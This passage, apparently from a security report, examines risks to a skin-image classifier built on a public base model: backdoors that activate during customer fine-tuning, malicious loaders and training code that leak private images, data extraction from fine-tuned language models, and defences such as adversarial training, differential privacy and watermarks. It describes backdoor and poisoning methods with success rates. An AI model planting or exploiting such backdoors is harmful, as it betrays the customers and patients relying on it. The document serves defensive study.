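Attackers can sometimes extract private training data without federated learning. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the supplier of an altered language model later extracts the private questions a customer used for fine-tuning, using only query access. A skin classifier returns ten probabilities instead of text, so an attacker can't ask it to repeat its training data in the same way. None of these attacks recovers images from the finished weights of a vision model trained privately with LoRA, but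 this gap in the evidence doesn't prove that adapters are safe.

### A backdoor that fine-tuning activates

Jin and colleagues designed their backdoor to stay dormant in the published base model until a customer fine-tunes it on clean images. The trigger changes no colour value by more than 8/255. In one test on a ResNet-50, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, so a company that examined only the download would have missed the backdoor.

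The attacker has no access to the customer's images or training process, but must know roughly what the product will do and what the target class means. They also need a small collection of images similar to the customer's. These requirements are easy to meet for the skin service because the class names and many skin photographs are public.

The usual attack success rate for a trigger δ and target class t is the share of all N test images that the product assigns to t when the trigger is present:

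$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i + \delta) = t\big]$$

Here g is the fine-tuned product. This counts images that belong to class t anyway, and images that the product would have assigned to t by mistake. The stricter Flip-ASR leaves both out. If y_i is the true class of image i,

$$\mathrm{Flip\text{-}ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t,\; g(x_i) \neq t,\; g(x_i+\delta) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}$$

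Jin and colleagues applied both measures to Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs in 21 classes. The target answers were "no tumor" for the tissue images and "parking lot" for the aerial photographs. In the tissue test, the customer fine-tuned on images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth. In the aerial test, the attacker prepared the backdoor with a different set of aerial photographs.

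| Base model | Test images | Product accuracy | ASR | Flip-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Tissue | 87.95% | 91.94% | 71.81% |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial | 89.00% | 94.11% | 87.46% |
| CLIP | Aerial | 92.27% | 61.04% | 48.91% |
| DINOv2 | Tissue | 99.32% | 71.54% | 40.47% |
| DINOv2 | Aerial | 91.34% | 55.78% | 39.74% |

DINOv2's result on tissue shows why the stricter measure matters. If half of the test images contain no tumour, an accurate product has an ASR of about 50% without any attack. An attack that hides the tumour in 40% of the tumour images adds another 20 points, bringing the total close to the 71.54% measured. Such an attack is still dangerous, but the usual measure makes it look nearly twice as effective as it is. The figure is also imprecise, with a margin of about 14 percentage points over five runs.

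The two DINOv2 figures for aerial pictures, 55.78% for the attack success rate (ASR) and 39.74% for the other measure, are inconsistent if each class has the same number of images. In that case, real parking lots can contribute at most about 4.8 points to the ASR, successful flips 37.8, and the product's ordinary errors 8.7, for a total of at most 51.3. The two measures may come from different runs, so 39.74% is the safer number to use.

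Jin and colleagues compared their attack on CLIP with the best earlier one over ten paired runs on tissue images. Their attack had an average success rate of 72.14%, against 65.34% for the earlier one (p = 0.0625). If the two attacks were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 6% of the time, just above the customary 5% limit, so it remains unclear whether the new attack is better on these images. The result doesn't suggest that CLIP is safe, especially as the earlier attack scored almost as high.

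The backdoor can fail if the attacker guesses wrong about the customer's images. When the attacker prepared for photographed house numbers and the customer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the Flip-ASR was 0.04%, compared with 45% when the customer used house numbers. Adapter tuning didn't stop the backdoor in the one run that tested it, where a ResNet-18 tuned with LoRA on house numbers had an ASR of 54.98%, about the same as after full fine-tuning.

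Other attacks target different ways of adapting the base model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor that becomes active when the customer uses prompt learning, which adapts a model without retraining all of it. The trigger then worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. The company can't protect itself just by picking one tuning method, because an attacker who anticipates the choice can plan for it.

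### Checking the publisher and the file

The skin company should first check who published the weights. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can upload a model, so a copy with a familiar name may not come from the original developer. The company should follow the link from the developer's website or paper to the official account, and record the exact version it downloads. This check won't protect the company if someone has taken over the account or if the publisher is dishonest.

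The company can then compare the file's hash with the one the publisher lists. A hash is a short code calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight gives a completely different code. The listed hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who controls the page can change both the file and the hash. A match shows only that the company received the file the publisher hashed, so the check won't detect tampering that happened earlier. The company should repeat the check for every update, because Ji and colleagues identify updates as a second way for altered models to enter a product.

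The next check is the file format, because some older formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when someone opens the file. Safetensors stores only the numbers and their labels, so loading it can't start a hidden program. Wen and colleagues point out that the format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

Known incidents show that malicious code is a practical problem. In December 2024, attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to releases of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for object detection. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose files ran malicious code when loaded. Neither case depended on altered weights. Help Net Security says researchers have no record of BadBone being used in deployed systems, but this is only mildly reassuring because the detectors researchers tried missed most of the altered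 models.

Even when the downloaded weights are genuine, the code used with them can contain an attack. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, hid malicious code in a training tool. During training, the code copied private images into the model's weights, and anyone who obtained the finished weights could extract the images almost perfectly in under a second. In a user study, 93.3% of participants failed to notice the code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) puts a similar attack into the code that defines a language model. The company should therefore review any code that comes with the model, or load the weights into a standard library's own version of the network.

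### Comparing copies and testing behaviour

The company can compare all 86 million weights directly with a second copy of the base from an independent source. If one copy uses lower precision, most weights should still agree to within about 0.05%, the rounding error of the common 16-bit format. The company should look at the largest differences as well as the average, because an attacker may have changed only a small part of the network. Two matching copies can still share a flaw if both come from the same altered original.

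Behavioural tests are the last check, and the company needs to run them before and after fine-tuning. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so measuring that accuracy reveals very little. Specialised detectors search for a small pattern that makes the model assign many different images to one class or compute the same features for them. Jin and colleagues tried two of these detectors, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, on five altered ResNet-50 models. Neither detector flagged any of the models before fine-tuning. Afterwards, Neural Cleanse flagged one but identified the wrong classes, and DECREE again flagged none.

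CLIP-Inspector did much better. It flagged all five altered CLIP models, and its repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.15% while keeping accuracy at 95%. But it works only on CLIP, so it wouldn't help a skin service built on DINOv2 or DINOv3.

The company should test again whenever it retrains the product. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues removed little-used parts of a fine-tuned ResNet-50, which reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 87% to 20% but also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean images restored the accuracy but also raised the ASR to 48%.

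If the company has a more trusted copy of the base model, it can fine-tune both copies on the same patient images and compare the two fine-tuned models on photographs with many kinds of added patterns. A large difference would justify rejecting the suspect copy, but finding no difference would show only that the tested patterns didn't include the trigger.

When checking for privacy backdoors, the company has an advantage over the attacker because it holds the training images and the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It can search for units whose weight changes closely resemble a single photograph or part of one. No published test shows how reliable this would be, and an attacker could store the images in a scrambled form that the search would miss.

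## Choosing defences when the attacker knows the base

Checking the download can confirm only that the company has the genuine weights, which an attacker can also download. The company can still train the product to resist altered photographs, use differential privacy to limit how much any one photograph influences the weights, and restrict what the service returns. Each measure reduces only some risks. Differential privacy, for example, doesn't stop a competitor from copying the head.

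### Training on altered photographs

The most direct way to make a product harder to fool is to train it on altered photographs. In adversarial fine-tuning, the company searches for the change δ to each photograph that most increases the product's error L, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

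Here g_θ is the product, y_i is the correct class, and ε is the pixel limit. With ten search steps per image, training takes about eleven times as much computing. Head-only tuning also limits this defence, because an altered photograph changes the frozen features as much as before and the head can only learn to ignore some of the change.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned products on CIFAR-10 images altered either by their own image-by-image attack or by PAP, which adds the same pattern to every image. They trained with perturbations of 4/255 and tested with perturbations of 10/255. The last three columns give the product's accuracy.

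| Base model | Trained against | Under Zheng's attack | Under PAP | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | Zheng's attack | 87.75% | 90.52% | 90.50% |
| AugReg | PAP | 26.25% | 97.89% | 97.69% |
| MAE | Zheng's attack | 94.52% | 93.82% | 96.44% |
| MAE | PAP | 96.25% | 97.10% | 96.45% |
| DINO | Zheng's attack | 88.13% | 89.72% | 89.08% |
| DINO | PAP | 24.35% | 98.36% | 98.28% |

Training against PAP left the AugReg and DINO products highly vulnerable to the other, stronger attack. The MAE product was the exception, probably because both attacks work through its early layers. Training against the stronger attack protected all three products from both attacks, but the AugReg and DINO versions were seven and nine points less accurate on ordinary images than the versions trained against PAP.

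In both attacks, the images are prepared on the public base model. An attacker who has extracted the product's hardened weights from a phone app can use those instead, and these results don't cover that case.

The company could also start from a base that its developers had already hardened. The robust base that kept attack success below 45% in Zheng's earlier test was an XCiT transformer trained on ImageNet with changes of up to 8/255. The success rate was almost 10 points higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, although the two products were about equally accurate on unaltered images. AdaptFormer performed so poorly on this base that the researchers mostly left it out. The choice of tuning method therefore seems to matter more with a robust base than with the ordinary ones, though one network is weak evidence.

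Gen-AF (2024) is an adversarial fine-tuning method for public encoders. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that it raised accuracy on attacked images from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones from 81.99% to 68.69%. A 13-point loss would be hard to accept in a product that detects melanoma.

That loss may be overstated. The two "after" figures also appear in the paper's comparison of defences on STL10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. In the paper's main results, for what seems to be the same encoder and dataset, the undefended product scored 66.14% on unaltered images and 46.23% on attacked ones. Compared with those scores, Gen-AF improved both figures, by about 3 and 16 points respectively. The "before" figures probably come from a different set-up, so the company would have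 to measure any loss on its own photographs.

### ZePAD and attackers who know about it

Lei and colleagues' own method, ZePAD, tries to avoid the trade-off by combining three networks. Two are public encoders that learned by different methods, and the company fine-tunes both on altered images. The company trains the third on its own unaltered images. Each network has a head that returns probabilities, and the product's answer is a weighted average of the three. If m_i is the highest probability that network i gives to any class, its weight is

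$$W_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k}, \qquad c_i = m_i\, e^{3(m_i - 0.5)}$$

A network that is 90% confident gets about ten times the weight of one that is 40% confident. Lei and colleagues expect the third network to be most confident about ordinary photographs and the hardened networks to be most confident about attacked photographs.

ZePAD was tested on small ResNet-18 encoders from 11 pretraining methods, mostly against the AdvEncoder attack with a perturbation limit of 10/255. With encoders pretrained on ImageNet, ZePAD raised average accuracy on STL10 from 36% to 71% for attacked images and from 64% to 81% for unaltered ones.

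The second gain is weak evidence that the defence does not reduce accuracy. The undefended product seems to be a head on an unchanged public encoder, whereas ZePAD trains three networks for the task. An ordinary fully fine-tuned product would be a fairer comparison. When the encoders had been pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and the task was also CIFAR-10, average accuracy on unaltered images rose by only 0.23 points, and for one encoder it fell from 96.22% to 92.39%.

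Much of the protection also comes from using networks that the attacker didn't target. In a test on animal photographs, an undefended product classified 35.46% of attacked images correctly. Combining three networks without adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 59.40%, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 74.71%. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from the extra networks.

Lei and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the public weights of both encoders. Average accuracy under attack was 80% on CIFAR-10, 89% on house numbers and 52% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, where the worst pair of encoders scored 31%. They call this a white-box test, but the attacker did not have the hardened weights, the heads or the third network.

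The tests also used existing attacks, which were designed without ZePAD in mind. An attacker who knew the whole design could look for a change that misleads all three networks at once, or try to make just one network very confident in a wrong answer, since the formula would then give it most of the weight. Lei and colleagues didn't test either kind of attack, or Zheng's image-by-image attack, so it's still unknown how well ZePAD works against someone who has studied it.

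A service can also use the difference in confidence to detect attacks. Lei and colleagues flagged an image when the hardened networks' confidence exceeded the third network's by more than 0.1. This test was right 83% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64% on house numbers. If the skin service's test were right 83% of the time on both ordinary and attacked images, it would wrongly flag about 170 of every 1,000 genuine patient photographs.

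ZePAD took about 30% longer per image than a single network and used 2.3 times as much memory. The skin company would also have to train the third network on only 5,000 photographs, which may be too few.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one training image. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible results,

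$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

This ε is a privacy budget and has nothing to do with the pixel limit. A smaller budget means stronger privacy.

The definition limits membership inference directly. Let D contain a particular patient's photograph and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the trained products that would make the attacker decide the photograph was in the training data. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR and the one on the right is its FPR, so

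$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times \mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

Rehn and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁵, which adds only 0.001 percentage points. Without it, the limits at an FPR of 0.1% are as follows.

| Privacy budget ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

At ε = 8, the formula gives an upper limit of 298% on the TPR, which rules nothing out because a TPR cannot exceed 100%. The earlier estimate for a head-only skin service without privacy measures was a TPR of 2.8%. The guaranteed limit is lower than that only if ε is below about 3.3. For a fully fine-tuned service, with an estimated TPR of 7% to 13%, ε has to be below about 4.2 to 4.9.

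Private training with a larger privacy budget may still make real attacks less successful, but the company would have to show this by testing. It would also have to assume that the base model is genuine, because a tampered one can bring the leak close to the maximum the privacy guarantee allows.

The definition covers single photographs, not patients. If the company trained with ε = 1 on a dataset that included three photographs of one patient, the guarantee for that patient is only ε = 3, with a larger δ.

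### How private training works and what it costs

Ordinary training averages the gradients from a batch of images, and each gradient shows how one image would change the weights. Private training first shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, then adds random noise:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i\in B} g_i \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

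B is the batch, g_i is the gradient from image i, and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping shortens the gradients to limit each image's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Every step uses some of the privacy budget.

The formula gives a reason to train fewer weights. The noise has a typical total length of σC√d, where d is the number of trained weights, while no photograph contributes more than C. For the same σ and C, full fine-tuning of the skin service adds about 106 times as much noise as head-only tuning, and LoRA adds about six times as much. Accuracy doesn't fall in the same proportion, because much of the noise goes in directions that hardly affect the task. But training fewer weights may weaken the defence against altered photographs, since full fine-tuning preserved more of the protection provided by Zheng's robust base than LoRA did. A company that wants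 both kinds of protection would have to test how they interact.

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) measures that trade-off on five collections of chest radiographs. The main results compare starting weights for one convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Small. The scores are AUCs for detecting signs of disease, averaged over the five collections and given as percentages, so random guessing scores 50.

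| What the base learned from | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| Web images, without labels (DINOv3) | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Chest radiographs | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Chest radiographs, with private training | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 |

With DINOv3, the strict budget (ε = 1) lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. Relaxing it to ε = 9 recovered only about two of those points and gave up the useful guarantee. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite a review of 74 studies in which medical models remained clinically useful near ε = 10 but commonly lost accuracy near ε = 1, especially with small, varied groups of patients. A budget that keeps a product useful may therefore be too loose to limit membership inference at a 0.1% FPR.

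The amount of private data matters too. The smallest collection had 12,000 training radiographs, more than twice as many images as the skin company has. At the strict budget, the score on that collection fell from 88.5 to 59.4 with the ImageNet base and from 90.2 to 77.9 with DINOv3. These figures don't translate directly to skin photographs, but the skin company should expect a noticeable drop in its own score.

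Better training methods can recover some accuracy. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) introduced a variant of LoRA and tested it on Swin transformers in federated learning. At ε = 1, the variant reached 60.68% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, nearly 17 points more than RoLoRA, an earlier variant. With a smaller transformer, tightening ε from 3 to 1 lowered accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-100 and one on Tiny-ImageNet. All these results are for private training, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost compared with non-private training.

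The training settings also matter. According to Rehn and colleagues, developers usually tune only the step size and keep the clipping limit and batch size fixed. In the experiments, no single combination worked best everywhere. Tighter privacy worked better with smaller batches and a higher clipping limit, although existing theory predicted that a lower limit would work better. Poor settings did the most harm on difficult images and on classes with many of them. If melanoma is such a class, average accuracy could hide a dangerous loss, so the company should compare the private and ordinary products class by class.

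### The people in the base model's training data

Private fine-tuning protects only the images the company adds. Developers usually treat the base's training data as public, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues argue that this is hard to defend when the data came from patients. This matters because, in their results, a base trained on other people's radiographs lost the least accuracy under private fine-tuning. The skin company could probably improve its private product by using a base trained on skin photographs, but the privacy guarantee wouldn't cover the people in those photographs.

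One solution is for the base's developer to use private training as well. In the radiograph experiment, this lowered the score by about five points at the strict budget, but the resulting base still scored four points higher than DINOv3. The skin company can't add this protection to a base that someone else has already trained. It can only choose a different base, or find out where the pretraining images came from and whether the people in them agreed to their use.

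### Making a copy harder to build

Adapter tuning or full fine-tuning stops a competitor from solving for the head, but not from training a copy on the service's outputs. Limiting those outputs can't fully prevent copying either, because any outputs useful to customers can also be used to train a copy.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* lists query monitoring, altered outputs and access limits among the defences a service can use, and warns that protection can reduce service quality. How much these measures slow an attacker depends on the attack.

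Returning only labels makes the exact head calculation much harder, raising the estimated number of queries from 769 to about 70,000. It does much less to stop an attacker from training a copy, since 5,000 labels were enough for 91% agreement in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It also blocks LiRA in its usual form, which needs probabilities, but an attacker can still see whether the product classified a photograph correctly, which is weak evidence that the photograph was in the training data.

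Rounding probabilities also slows the exact calculation, although an attacker can average out much of the error with more queries. If the company adds random noise instead, it should add the same noise whenever it receives the same photograph, or the attacker can remove it by averaging repeated answers. Noise in a medical probability could also mislead a doctor. Broad bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" would reveal less and avoid false precision.

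Rate limits work best when the system returns only labels. At 100 photographs a day, one account could collect enough probabilities for the exact calculation in eight days, while the label-only calculation would take almost two years. Collecting enough answers for a 5,000-query copy would take 50 days. Ten accounts could do each of these in a tenth of the time, so the limit is useful only if the company checks who its customers are.

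Monitoring can catch careless attackers. If one account sends thousands of pictures of sofas and aeroplanes to a skin-image service, the company has good reason to suspend it. But an attacker who uploads ordinary skin photographs is hard to tell apart from a busy clinic. The company could compare incoming photographs with public skin collections, since real patients' new photographs shouldn't appear in them. Doctors testing the service may use the same collections, though, so the company should ask the customer about an alert before banning the account.

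### Proving that someone made a copy

A watermark is a secret behaviour that the company trains into its product so it can recognise copies. Many watermarks use a trigger, such as a logo, that makes the product give a particular wrong answer. These watermarks often disappear during copying because the attacker's queries never contain the trigger, so the copy never learns the response.

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds the trigger from ordinary training images. The owner combines images from two classes in a secret way and trains the product to put the result in a third class. In the skin service, half of an eczema photograph joined to half of a psoriasis photograph might produce the answer "ordinary mole". The owner also trains on images combined in other ways, each labelled with one of its two true classes, so that only the secret combination triggers the watermark. The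 training also keeps the outputs for watermark images similar to those for normal images, which makes a copy more likely to learn the watermark behaviour.

Copies gave the secret answer to 83.25% of watermark images on average, or 64.04% when they used a different architecture from the original. Lv and colleagues treat a rate above 30% as a sign of copying. Further fine-tuning left the rate at 81.05%, and removing little-used parts left it at 69.68%. In one comparison, copies retained an earlier watermark only 3.37% of the time.

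If an independent ten-class model gave the secret answer 10% of the time, it would have about a one in 14,000 chance of reaching the 30% threshold, which is 15 of the 50 watermark images. The company should check the 10% figure on independent skin classifiers, because some combined images may naturally look like the third class.

In the tests, the attacker is assumed to query the product with images similar to its training data. A copy trained on unrelated photographs might learn less of the watermark. But an exact copy of the head would keep any watermark, because it gives the same answer as the product to every photograph.

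A watermark doesn't stop anyone from making or using a copy, and the company needs access to a suspect service to test for it. It is also a deliberate backdoor in a medical product, so the company would have to make sure that no real photograph could plausibly trigger the wrong answer, and would probably have to explain the feature to anyone auditing the model.

### Whether to hide the base

The company could also refuse to name its base. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, review the long argument in computer security over this kind of secrecy. They accept that hiding a well-protected design can make an attack harder, because attackers must first work out how the system operates, but they object to using secrecy as the main protection. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military system should stay secure even if the enemy stole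 it. A company that depends on a secret has little protection left once the secret is out, and it may have neglected other defences because it felt safe.

Keeping its base secret gives the skin service some protection, because an attacker who guesses the wrong base usually makes weaker attack images and less accurate copies. But the secret is hardest to keep when the company freezes the base, because fingerprinting works best then. Full fine-tuning hides the base better, though an attacker with a short list of candidates can prepare images on each one and see which images work.

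Secrecy also has drawbacks for people who aren't attackers. If researchers discover a weakness in a public base, a hospital can't tell whether the skin service shares it unless the company has named its base. Open weights let outsiders look for weaknesses without the company's permission, and if the base's developer fixes one, every product built on that base can benefit.

That benefit depends on someone looking for the flaw, and attackers can look too. A repaired base also has different weights and features, so each company must tune its product again and repeat its tests. The old weights stay in circulation, and attackers can keep using them against products that haven't switched to the repaired base.

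Hall and colleagues use the history of anonymous data to show how public attacks can improve practice. Companies including AOL and Netflix released user data they believed was anonymous, and others then identified people in it. Organisations became more cautious about publishing such data, and researchers developed more precise ideas of privacy, including differential privacy.

Hall and colleagues point out a limit to the comparison with ordinary software. A software company can usually publish its design and keep its customers' data separate, but a trained model mixes the two because its weights depend on the training images. The skin company can name its public base without exposing anything about its patients, but publishing the product's weights would make it easier to mount white-box attacks and reconstruct training images. The company could replace a stolen encryption key, but it couldn't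 take back what leaked weights reveal about a patient.

A reasonable compromise is to name the base to customers and auditors, keep the tuned weights private, and assume in every test that the attacker knows the base. The company should also let outsiders test the service. Hall and colleagues note that the terms of many AI services forbid or discourage such research. A private address for reports, with an agreed delay before publication, would give the company time to fix a flaw and give researchers some assurance that they won't face legal threats.

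Hall and colleagues also recommend stating clearly what a system does not protect against. The skin company might say that it tested changes of up to 8/255 made with the public base, but that it makes no claim about attackers who have the tuned weights. Before finalising this list, it should check the latest guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.
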